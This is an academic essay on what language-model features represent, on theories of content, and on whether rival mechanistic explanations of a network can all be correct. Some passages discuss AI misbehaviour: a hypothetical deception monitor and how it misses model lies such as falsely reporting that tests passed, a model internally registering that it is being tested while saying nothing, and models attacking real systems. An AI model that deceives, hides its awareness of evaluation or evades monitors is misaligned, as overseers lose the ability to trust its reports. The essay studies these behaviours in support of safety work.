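The weights and activations are the same in every column. The columns disagree only about which activations are mistakes, as they did for the network that almost adds. Counting the mistakes doesn't help much, because the count depends on the texts. "What people say" does best on these four, but a few more recipes for Welsh rabbit would put the word ahead. (Quine's undetached rabbit parts would be a fifth candidate, but no text would separate them from the animal.)

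### Information, use and error

Many theories of content rely on information, use or both, as Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. According to an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to a use principle, it represents whatever later processing and behavior are directed at. Chalmers notes that Jacqueline Harding adds a third condition, that the state must be able to misrepresent.

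The rabbit feature carries information about all four candidates, since rabbits, the word "rabbit" and people's opinions about rabbits tend to appear in the same texts. The feature might correlate most strongly with the animal on a forum for pet owners and with the word in a cookbook. The information condition therefore selects none of the four until someone decides which circumstances are relevant.

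Researchers usually test use by intervening. Chalmers describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When researchers amplified the feature, the model kept writing about the bridge. If a rabbit feature were also active for photographs of rabbits, and amplifying it made the model write "lapin" in French, it would be hard to argue that the feature was about an English word in the text. Anyone who thought it was about the next word would at least have to include translations of "rabbit". But amplifying the feature should make the model write more about rabbits whether the feature is about the animal, what people say or the next word, because a plain language model only produces text.

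Harding's third condition rules out the suggestion that the feature is about whatever activates it, since the feature could then never be wrong. The condition also counts against one version of the suggestion that the feature means "rabbit" is likely to come next. If "likely" means likely according to this model, the feature helps to make itself correct by raising the probability of "rabbit". The content therefore has to be that "rabbit" is likely to come next in human writing, which the model can get wrong.

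To test for misrepresentation, researchers could activate the rabbit feature while the model processes a text about a tortoise, then ask the model to describe the animal. Suppose it describes fur and long ears. The model is now treating the tortoise as a rabbit, but people also mention fur and long ears when they talk about rabbits. Together, the three conditions can rule out the word "rabbit" as what the feature is about, but they leave at least two candidates, the animal and what people say about it. Chalmers regards the possibility of error as a test that a theory of content should pass, not as a way to find the content. The rabbit example supports this view, because all four candidates allow errors but differ on which activations are errors.

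### Selection history and the frog

A theorist could choose among the correlations by asking which of them explains why the state exists. This is the main idea of teleosemantics, which *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) introduces with the example of a frog. The frog shoots out its tongue at small dark moving things, which are often flies but can also be pellets from an air gun. Some internal state connects what the frog sees to this response. According to teleosemantics, the content of the state is the condition under which having it helped the frog's ancestors survive and reproduce. Snapping at pellets never helped them, so the state isn't about pellets, even though pellets reliably cause it.

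This still leaves several candidates. The frog's ancestors detected small dark moving things to catch flies, and caught flies to eat, and all of this helps explain their success. Suppose a frog snaps 100 times, at 90 flies and 10 pellets. The state is true all 100 times if it means "small dark moving thing", but only 90 times if it means "fly". However, the frog gets a meal every time "fly" is true, compared with an average of 0.9 meals when "small dark moving thing" is true. Reading the state as "fly" therefore makes it less reliable but more useful when true, and the selection history doesn't determine which matters more.

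Ruth Millikan holds that a state's content depends on what the systems that use it need in order to succeed. On this view, the state that triggers a frog's tongue is about something like food. Karen Neander objected that this makes contents far too specific. A male hoverfly chases females, and his ancestors left offspring only when the female was fertile and survived long enough to lay eggs. On Millikan's view, a male who chases an infertile female would seem to be misrepresenting her. Neander thinks the frog's state is about the small dark moving thing, because a frog that snaps at a pellet is working exactly as it should. But the frog responds even more directly to the pattern of light on its retina, and few people think its state is about that.

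The same disagreement arises for a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Neander's approach would make the rabbit feature about the words that activate it, which include "rabbit" but probably also "bunny" and "burrow". Millikan's would make it about the condition that made the feature useful during training, namely that "rabbit" or a related word was about to appear. It is less clear how either approach could make the feature about the animal itself.

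### Whether the frog's state needs a single content

In the dispute about the frog, Bergman argues that the frog's state has no single content and that this is harmless. The state is indeterminate only between a few related conditions, much as "bald" has no exact boundary but clearly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. Kripke's sceptic, by contrast, allowed any continuation of "plus", which would make meaning impossible. If an English sentence were indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there", a frog that understood English could still use it to find food.

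Bergman also has a positive argument for accepting all the candidate contents. Philosophers disagree about which content a correct theory should assign to the frog, so they have nothing to test their theories against. Some expect content to explain why the behavior makes sense, which favors flies or food. Others expect it to reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favors small dark moving things. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the two sides have noticed different real properties and disagree only about which to call "the content". This is not a proof, since philosophers disagree for many other reasons too, but it's hard to name a fact about the frog that either side has missed.

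Bergman doesn't expect human beliefs to have the same problem, because they play a part in so many inferences. He imagines a frog that learns not to snap after hearing the pop of an air gun. If its state were about small dark moving things, the frog would be getting worse at detecting them while getting better at feeding itself. It makes more sense to say the state was about flies or food all along. Similarly, if many kinds of evidence can produce a belief, it isn't about any one of them, and if it can guide many kinds of action, it isn't about the success of any one of them.

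The rabbit feature is more like a belief than like the frog's state in this respect. Many different phrases activate it, and the model can use it to choose a pronoun, continue a story or answer a question about the number of legs. By Bergman's reasoning, this counts against taking the feature to be about the word "rabbit", which is only one of its triggers, or about the next word, which is only one of its uses. It doesn't settle whether the feature is about the animal or about what people say, because nearly every use of the feature succeeds equally well with either content. Bergman also admits that his argument about inference is not conclusive, because the frog's state might simply change its content when the frog learns to ignore pellets.

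### What training selects in a language model

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some internal states of language models are about the world and not just about text. They require that such a state carry information about something in the world, even if only indirectly, and that training selected the state because it carries that information.

The chain from rabbits to the model is easy to find. People see rabbits and write about them, and the model learns from what they write. Humans depend on similar chains when they think about quarks or ancient cities, but a text-only model depends on them for everything.

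For the second requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot and that developers use to make its answers more helpful, harmless and factually accurate. If the rabbit feature survives fine-tuning because it helps the model give accurate answers about rabbits, its function depends on facts about rabbits, so on this theory the feature is about the animal. They argue more cautiously that text prediction may be enough in a restricted domain such as a board game, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict legal moves. On their view, a state's content depends on what training selected it for, so a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

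Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the relevant question is how a representation connects to what it refers to, but thinks the problem is still unsolved. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) starts from the same kind of theory but argues that features in a model without fine-tuning represent how often words appear together (co-occurrence statistics). For the rabbit feature, this is closest to the next-word content. According to the paper, fine-tuning then redirects representations toward human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgments of the model's answers, so the content of the fine-tuned feature would be what people say.

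The two theories give different results when people are wrong. Rabbits should eat mostly hay or grass, but many people think they live on carrots. Suppose a model recommends carrots and the people who rate its answers approve. Training has rewarded a mistake if the feature is about rabbits, but the feature has worked correctly if it is about what people say about them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the raters were supposed to reward accuracy, and that across many questions they mostly did. That is reasonable, but it raises the frog problem again. The raters' approval is like the small dark moving thing, because training responds to it directly, and truth is like the fly, because it is what the training was for. Their case is stronger where developers can check answers without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by running a program to see whether it works. It is weaker for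 rabbits, unless the raters consult sources that somebody has checked against real rabbits.

Bergman would presumably say the feature has both contents. For most purposes that would be harmless, since what people say about rabbits is usually true. But it would matter to a researcher using such features to find out whether a model was telling the truth or repeating a popular mistake.

### What people use the model for

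Training history may not fix what a feature is about. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that AI systems are artifacts, so their functions come from what people design, deploy or use them for. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component gets its function from its contribution to the function of the whole system, even if nobody knows about that contribution. For example, Roman concrete lasted unusually well in seawater because minerals in it formed plate-like structures. On this view, the minerals had the function of forming those structures, even though the Romans didn't know the structures existed.

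The same rabbit feature could then have any of the four contents:

| what people use the model for | content of the rabbit feature |
|---|---|
| finding every page of an archive that mentions "rabbit" | the word |
| answering vets' questions | the animal |
| suggesting the next word on a phone keyboard | the next word |
| summarizing public opinion about pets | what people say |

This explains why the feature can be wrong about Welsh rabbit when a vet uses it but right when someone uses it to search an archive, just as one network made different errors at the weather station and the bank. It also suits interpretability researchers, who usually want to know why a model fails at the task people currently use it for.

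The theory is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which may help a vet and summarize opinions in the same conversation. Even for a single use, several descriptions of the feature's contribution can be true. For example, the feature helps a vet by tracking the animal, but it does that by tracking what people have written about the animal.

A selection theory and a deployment theory also differ about a model with no training history. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained model. On a selection theory, the rabbit feature in the copy would have no content, because no training selected it. On a deployment theory, it would have the same content as the original once people used the two models in the same way. Both theories imply that a researcher can't work out what a feature is about from the weights alone.

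### Charity and rationality

Another approach is to start with the whole system and look for the beliefs and desires that would make sense of it. Donald Davidson called this radical interpretation in a 1973 article. Like Quine's linguist, his interpreter observes only behavior, but has to work out the speaker's beliefs and desires as well as the meanings of the words. These depend on each other. Someone who says "that's a rabbit" about a hare may have a false belief about the animal, or may use "rabbit" for hares too. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer interpretations on which the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent.

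Suppose a model says that rabbits have long ears, dig burrows and live on carrots. If its word "rabbit" referred to a word, or to a context in which a word is likely, all three statements would be false, because words and contexts don't have ears, dig or eat. Charity therefore rules out both readings. If "rabbit" refers to the animal, the first two statements are true and the third is false. But if the model's beliefs are about what people say, all three are true, because people do say these things. An interpreter who only counted true beliefs would have to prefer this last reading.

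In a 1974 reply to Davidson, David Lewis put more weight on rationality. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. The interpreter should attribute beliefs that Karl's experience gave him reason to form, and beliefs and desires that together give him reason to act as he does. The model's statement about carrots still has two good explanations under these requirements. An interpreter could attribute to the model a desire to tell the truth and a belief that rabbits live on carrots, or a desire to repeat what people say and a belief that people say this. The model's training texts support both beliefs.

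A question that states the popular opinion can help show whether a model represents rabbits or what people say about them. If a user writes, "Everyone tells me rabbits live on carrots. Is that true?", and the model answers, "No, they need mostly hay", it isn't just repeating the popular opinion. An interpreter could still say that it repeats what vets say. But if the model also corrected vets when their advice conflicted with measurements, that interpretation would need another exception, and it would be more natural to say that the model represents rabbits.

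Davidson accepted that several interpretations of a person might do equally well, but denied that this makes the person's states of mind vague or unreal. He held that the interpretations describe one reality in different ways, much as 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Bergman contrasts this with his own position that the frog's state really has several contents, so a description that leaves one out is incomplete.

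Charity also applies to the model's beliefs as a whole, so it doesn't directly determine what the feature is about. A model could have beliefs about rabbits while this feature tracked only the word "rabbit".

### Adding facts about the mechanism

Chalmers adapts Lewis's project to AI and calls the result propositional interpretability. The interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings. From these, the interpreter tries to work out the network's propositional attitudes, such as believing that a rabbit is in the garden or wanting one to be there. Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's goals and judgments with a probability for each judgment. To avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, he also allows simpler attitudes, like a thermostat's goal of reaching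 70 degrees.

Finding a feature for a concept isn't enough to tell which proposition a model represents. A rabbit feature could be active when the model represents that there is a rabbit in the garden, that there isn't one, or that it should put one there. Chalmers cites work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who used one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match the names with the countries. They could then read off a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy".

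Similar probes might help to tell whether a feature is about the animal or about what people say. Suppose a model reads a story in which a magician secretly moves a rabbit from a hat to a box. If the activations connect the rabbit to the box, and separately connect the audience's belief to the hat, then the model distinguishes where the rabbit is from where people think it is. Researchers could then change the first connection and check whether the model gives a new answer to "Where is the rabbit?" but the same answer to "Where will the audience look?" If it does, "what people say" is a poor description of the state that represents the rabbit's location. That state could still be about what the narrator says, because the model's only information about this rabbit comes from the story.

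Chalmers calls it "tricky" whether the attitudes of language models are mainly about words or also about the world. He thinks the models can represent at least some of the world's structure, and may inherit meanings from the human language they use. This favors the view that the feature is about the animal, but not decisively. He says nobody has a complete theory for getting from computational facts to attitudes. Explaining content by information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like democracy. Explaining it by use works better for abstract concepts, but often doesn't settle which of several contents is the right one.

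### Externalism

Even with no data missing, the mechanism may not be enough to fix what a feature is about. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they refer to their own liquid, even if their brains are in the same states as ours. Externalists hold that content depends on the surroundings in this way. If another planet had an unrelated species that looked and behaved like rabbits, its inhabitants might write the same texts as we do and train a model with the same weights as ours. For an externalist, the rabbit features in the two models would be about different animals.

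Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend externalism for AI. Their main example is an imaginary system called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550. When she asks what makes that number an assessment of her credit, the bank shows her a network with ten layers of 128 neurons, but it can't tell her what one middle neuron's output of 13,483 means. The network's training history is more helpful. The programmers trained it on millions of old cases, comparing its scores with those of human assessors. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to predict people's politics or favorite films.

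Cappelen and Dever start from Kripke's theory of names, which is separate from his quus argument. On that theory, a name refers to a thing because a chain of uses leads back to it, even if the speaker knows little about it. They think existing theories of this kind are too tied to human beings, so they develop a more abstract version for AI. On this approach, the rabbit feature would most naturally be about the animal, because the chain leads from the model through its training texts to people who named and described rabbits.

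But the chain also passes through those people's opinions. SmartCredit's score of 550 for Lucie is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be about how likely she is to repay or about what an old-fashioned assessor would have thought of her. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the theory of content that gives the interpreter the most knowledge. The bank learns more by treating 550 as a measure of risk if the assessors were good at their jobs, but if they were prejudiced, it would be safer to treat the score as a record of their opinions. So the choice depends partly on how reliable the assessors were, which nobody could find out from the network.

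Chalmers suggests ways to reconcile interpretability with externalism. When researchers know the surroundings, they can include them in their data. Otherwise, they can use a description that would fit either planet, such as "the small long-eared burrowing animal around here". Such a description is enough to predict what the model will write, but it leaves open which species the feature is about.

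All of this assumes that a human concept fits the feature. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a model's training is so unlike a human life that the model's contents may not match our concepts, and *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* considers whether AI systems also need a fundamentally different theory of content. The rabbit feature might be about some category useful for predicting text that has no name in English. Then none of the four labels would be right, but each might be close enough to pass many tests.

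### Whether the methods need behavioral tests

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that the mechanistic methods behind propositional interpretability are too fragile to identify beliefs, desires and intentions. One of their examples is the search for a "truth direction", a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. An early probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Later work found a more general direction and a second one that depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

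Friedman and Duede worry that even a successful probe may have found something other than truth. True statements are often also reasonable, common knowledge or widely believed by experts, so a probe trained to detect one of these properties could be detecting another. The same problem arises in deciding whether a feature is about rabbits or about what people say about rabbits. To distinguish truth from popular opinion, a probe trained on true and false sentences about rabbits would need many examples in which popular opinion is wrong.

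Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for a practical purpose. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training and instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see.

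Friedman and Duede's criticism of current probes is fair, but it mostly shows underdetermination, which the right behavioral tests could resolve. But if researchers relied on behavior alone, they would be back in the position of Davidson's interpreter, who can explain the same sentence with two different sets of beliefs and goals. Friedman and Duede recommend continuing mechanistic work but treating it as the smaller part of the job.

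Behavioral and mechanistic evidence are most useful together. Suppose a model can order food for a real rabbit and receives the rabbit's weight from an electronic scale every day. Posts on a pet forum keep recommending carrots, but the rabbit is losing weight. If the model switches to hay, and stops making such corrections when researchers turn off the rabbit feature, the feature is helping the model respond to the animal and not just to what people say about it. A model that only answers questions may never face a conflict between the two, and then neither its behavior nor its mechanism may favor one content over the other.

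## The pragmatist view: an explanation need not be the only correct one

When neither behavior nor mechanism favors one interpretation of a neural network over another, a pragmatist would question the need to choose between them. A city can have both a street map and a map of its water pipes. Either map can contain mistakes, but nobody expects one of them to be the only correct map of the city. Pragmatists can likewise say that an explanation of a network can be wrong, but that several different explanations can be correct.

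### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) explains how a description can depend on an observer's choices and still be about something real. In his example, a program prints ten rows of 90 dots, which form five black squares separated by four white ones, and adds random noise. Listing the color of every dot takes 900 bits. If the noise reverses one dot in ten, describing the squares takes a few bits and identifying the reversed dots takes about 422 more. If the noise reverses half the dots, identifying them takes the full 900 bits, and the pattern is gone. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has noticed it.

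The same set of dots can contain more than one real pattern. One observer may use a simple pattern and accept many exceptions, while another uses a more complicated pattern with fewer. Dennett thought they could choose on practical grounds, and that there might be no deeper fact about which choice was correct. Likewise, he thought two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to the same person, and even predict different actions, while both did much better than guessing. He connected this possibility with Quine's indeterminacy of translation.

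The pragmatist view accounts well for how two imperfect explanations of a network can both be worth having. But suppose each explanation predicts 97% of the network's outputs and they fail on different inputs. When they disagree on an input, at least one must be wrong, because the network gives only one output. A researcher who cares about that input has a factual reason to prefer whichever explanation predicts the output correctly.

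### Explanations as answers to questions

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the question depends on context. He divided a why-question into the fact to be explained, a set of alternatives to it, and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam rather than Eve ate it, or why he ate an apple rather than a pear.

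The pet network, which multiplies the number of dogs by 2 and adds the number of cats, gives 7 dollars for three dogs and one cat. Several people could ask why:

| why 7 dollars ... | answer |
|---|---|
| and not 6? | there is a cat in the photograph |
| and not 5? | there are three dogs instead of two |
| and not 4, the number of animals? | the output weight for dogs is 2 |
| and not 7 euros? | the engineers trained the network on prices in dollars |

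All four answers are true, and asking for the single correct one would be a mistake.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation. If somebody counts the positions of the planets as relevant, astrology can explain why President Kennedy died on the day he did. Alignment maps have the same problem, since a free enough choice of map lets any suitable network run any algorithm for its task. A pragmatist about networks therefore needs to restrict what counts as relevant, and causal relevance is the obvious restriction. The cat is part of the explanation because removing it from the photograph lowers the output to 6. The researcher's interests determine the question, but they don't affect how the output changes when the cat is removed.

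### Two formulations of mechanics

Physics has a well-known case of two theories that nobody needs to choose between. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, where x is its distance from the resting position, v its velocity and p its momentum. The Lagrangian formulation uses the difference between two energies:

- L = ½mv² − ½kx²
- d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x, which gives m × acceleration = −kx

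The Hamiltonian formulation uses their sum, and has two equations:

- H = p²/2m + ½kx²
- dx/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x = −kx

Since p is mv, the two Hamiltonian equations together also give m × acceleration = −kx. Physicists can translate between the formulations with p = ∂L/∂v and H = pv − L. They use whichever makes a calculation easier, and few would ask which one is the correct description of the spring.

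The two descriptions of the pet network's hidden layer, dogs and cats or total and difference, are related in the same way. Some philosophers think one formulation of mechanics is closer to the truth. Jill North argued in 2009 that the Hamiltonian formulation is, because it needs less mathematical structure. Someone could make a similar argument for one description of a network, but the network's outputs alone would not be enough to support it.

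The comparison applies only when a translation like this exists. Without one, two explanations whose predictions have matched in every test so far may still predict different results in the next case.

### When two explanations conflict

It is easy to confuse having several explanations with having incompatible ones:

| two claims about one network | how they differ | can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
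| "It gives 7 because there is a cat" and "It gives 7 because dogs count double" | different questions | yes |
| "It compares the two objects in each pair" and "It takes weighted sums and applies ReLU" | different levels of detail | yes |
| "Its hidden layer gives the numbers of dogs and cats" and "Its hidden layer gives their total and difference" | different notation | yes |
| "It gets its answer by comparing x1 with x2" and "It gets its answer by comparing x1 with x3 instead" | same question, incompatible answers | no |

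Conflicts also occur in real research, and *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with one. Teams led by Bilal Chughtai and Dashiell Stander studied the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other. Both teams wanted to know how the model did the task, so we can't resolve the conflict by saying that they had different purposes. A third team, led by Wilson Wu, went back to the networks, found structure that the others had missed, and offered a fuller description as a step toward unifying the two explanations. Going back to the networks was the right response, because the disagreement might have been only underdetermination.

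Williams and colleagues criticize the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts, which some researchers call "carving neural networks at their joints". They argue that the phrase implies complex systems have one natural division, and that examples from biology count against this. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a larger mechanism, then explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real than the other, and which one matters depends on the purpose. For a neural network, the purpose might be to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception.

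This is a strong argument for using several levels. But ion channels and firing neurons don't conflict, because the channels are part of how the neuron fires. So the argument supports accepting both claims in each of the first three rows of the table, but not in the last. One of the claims in the last row would fail the standard that Williams and colleagues propose. They value explanations that support prediction and intervention, and the two claims imply different results when someone changes the stored comparison.

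### Whether networks contain their own explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behavior, which researchers can extract. They call this the ur-explanation, the idealized account of the network's behavior in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, so matching its outputs isn't enough.

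Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this with the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers of science use to argue that successful theories are approximately true. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, for example, and it would be miraculous if it worked so well while relativity was badly wrong. First, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks' activations probably correspond to things in the world, because networks make accurate predictions about data they weren't trained on. Second, they argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation. They also conclude that each network's ur-explanation is unique.

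The argument gives some reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly true, but it doesn't show that only one explanation is correct. The dogs-and-cats description and the total-and-difference description both predict every activation in the pet network exactly, and neither success is a miracle, because both descriptions are true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reasonably reply that these are one explanation in two notations, but a pragmatist would agree with that.

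The no-miracles argument also requires that false explanations rarely succeed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so it is unsurprising when a researcher finds one. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit rivals and estimating the uncertainty. The argument is much stronger for an explanation that passes a test its rivals fail.

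Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it, because people start with different concepts and want to use the explanation for different things. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that features are linear and that few are active at once. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. Their realism is therefore compatible with a good deal of pragmatism, since the network's structure can be a fact even if the amount of it worth reporting depends on the reader.

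Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, is more optimistic about finding the right parts. It proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons and circuits are its understandable building blocks. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. With an improved architecture but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this holds widely, researchers will have a good reason to divide networks into neurons, but they will still have to decide what each neuron is about.

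### Using explanatory virtues to choose

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on four philosophical accounts of what makes an explanation good. The result is a list of explanatory virtues, which they regard as signs that an explanation is true. They consider simplicity and these two the most important for choosing between rivals:

- Fruitfulness is P(new data | E), the probability that an explanation E gives to data nobody had when they proposed it.
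- E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log P(old data | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity.

If k is the number of bits needed to write E down and the logarithm is in base 2, the second formula is the earlier description length with its sign reversed. An explanation is then hard to vary when no small edit would shorten the total description. The 50-bit algorithm with 30 errors fails this test if someone can add a 20-bit rule that covers all 30 errors.

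Virtues like these can eliminate many bad explanations, but they don't guarantee that only one will remain. Two very different explanations can each be better than any explanation similar to it, and which of the two is better may depend on how we measure complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures of simplicity that may rank explanations differently, and say that choosing a suitable one for interpretability is an open question.

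They also count practical usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness, and so as evidence that an explanation is true. Van Fraassen, by contrast, thought that simplicity and explanatory power were good reasons to use a theory, but not to believe it. Usefulness is some evidence of truth, since false beliefs about a machine tend to cause trouble eventually. The evidence is stronger if someone has used the explanation successfully in a situation where its rivals would have failed.

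### A change in research priorities

Interpretability teams have recently become more pragmatic in a different sense. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding networks by dividing them into interpretable components, but over the previous year moved toward work that should help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who only read a model's words may miss more problems. Another is that models have misbehaved in serious ways, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigators need to know why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

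These decisions about what to work on first are not evidence for indeterminacy. A team can postpone a question that has exactly one answer because the question is hard or other work is more urgent. If anything, the new work assumes that some questions have answers. Lindsey says that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and an investigator who found two incompatible answers would not want to report both as correct.

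Researchers still have reason to check whether a useful explanation is true. For example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. The training rewards them for recovering the original activations, and doesn't explicitly reward faithful text. The explanations still helped in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers were right to check these findings with independent methods, because the second model could in principle recover the activations from text that misleads human readers.

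### A deception monitor with two labels

Suppose a company wants to catch its language model lying. Its researchers find a feature that is active on many dishonest texts, and build a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature is active. They consider two labels for the feature, "the speaker intends to deceive" and "the text depicts deception". To choose, they collect 1,000 test texts. The labels agree on 980 of them, and they will differ much more often once the company uses the monitor:

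| kind of text | speaker intends to deceive | text depicts deception | tests | deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll tell them the tests passed, although they failed" | yes | yes | 480 | 50 |
| an honest answer about train times | no | no | 500 | 650 |
| a crime story about a swindler | no | yes | 15 | 200 |
| "All the tests passed", from a model that has just seen them fail | yes | no | 5 | 100 |

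Suppose the feature matches the second label and is active on exactly the texts that depict deception. In the tests, the label "the speaker intends to deceive" is still right 98% of the time. A team that required 95% would accept this label, and might well prefer it because the company wants to catch liars.

In deployment, that label is right for only 700 of every 1,000 texts. The monitor raises 250 alarms, 200 of them for harmless texts such as crime stories, and misses 100 of the 150 attempts to deceive. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right for 850 texts.

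The test results did contain a warning. The feature was active on all 15 crime stories and on none of the five bare lies, the reverse of what the company needed. This was easy to miss in the overall score because these 20 texts made up only 2% of the total. If the researchers had removed them as ambiguous, both labels would have scored 100%, and no amount of similar testing would have distinguished the two.

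*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes a similar failure in a real image model. CLIP, which matches images with text, identified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this mistake, but it was easy to explain once researchers looked inside the model and found neurons that respond to both images and written words. Kästner and Crook accept that how opaque a system is depends on what a person knows and wants to do. They also argue that safety requires knowing how the system is organized, because nobody can test every input.

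### When usefulness is enough

If the company only wants to sort texts like those in the tests, it can use either label and be right at least 98% of the time. For other purposes, one label can be clearly more useful. A children's website that wants to screen out stories about swindlers needs a detector for depicted deception. It can try the feature on its own stories, see that it works and use the second label, without a theory of what the feature is really about. The website still depends on a fact about the network, that the feature is active on those stories, but it can measure this directly.

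The company could also wait and see which label works better in deployment. By then it would have missed 100 lies in every 1,000 texts, and it would need some other way to find out which texts were lies. To choose a label before deployment, it needs to know how the feature responds to crime stories and bare lies. It could test the feature on more of these texts or examine what activates it.

Even a feature that works perfectly as an alarm might not help to prevent lies. Suppose the researchers find another feature that is active exactly when the model intends to deceive, on every text in the tests and in deployment. The feature could be part of what causes the model to lie, or it could be a record the network makes after something else has settled the answer. It works equally well as an alarm in either case, but switching it off will prevent lies only if it helps to cause them. For that purpose,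 the company needs to know whether the feature is part of the mechanism that produces the lies, which it can find out with an intervention.

Two labels might also agree on every possible text and every intervention, in which case the company could use the shorter one. A philosopher might still argue from the network's training history that the longer one gives the feature's true content, but the choice would not change which alarms the monitor raised or which lies the company could prevent.

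## How many circuits and algorithms fit one network

Most of the explanations discussed so far came from proofs or hand-wired networks, but trained networks have rival explanations too. The best-known case is the disagreement mentioned earlier between the teams led by Bilal Chughtai and Dashiell Stander.

### Two explanations of networks that combine permutations

A permutation reorders a row of objects, such as five cards. Reordering the cards twice has the same effect as a single reordering, and both teams trained networks to work out which one. Five cards have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. The network turns each permutation in a pair into a list of numbers, combines the two lists in one hidden layer of ReLU units, and scores each of the 120 possible answers.

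Chughtai's team proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. (They call such an assignment a representation, which has nothing to do with what an internal state is about.) On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and chooses the answer c that maximizes

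tr[ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)]

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes the combined effect of a and b, so the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup and concluded that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets. For example, all the permutations that move the first card to third place form a coset. The network gives the five places the codes 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. A neuron that helps to check whether the first card ends up fifth takes the code of the place where the first permutation puts that card, and subtracts the code of the place from which the second permutation moves a card to fifth. The result is 0 exactly when the two places are the same, which is when the first card ends up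 fifth.

ReLU also turns negative results into 0, so this neuron outputs 0 for half of the mismatches as well as for a match. Another neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output for those mismatches. Checks like this for every card and every place are enough to identify the answer.

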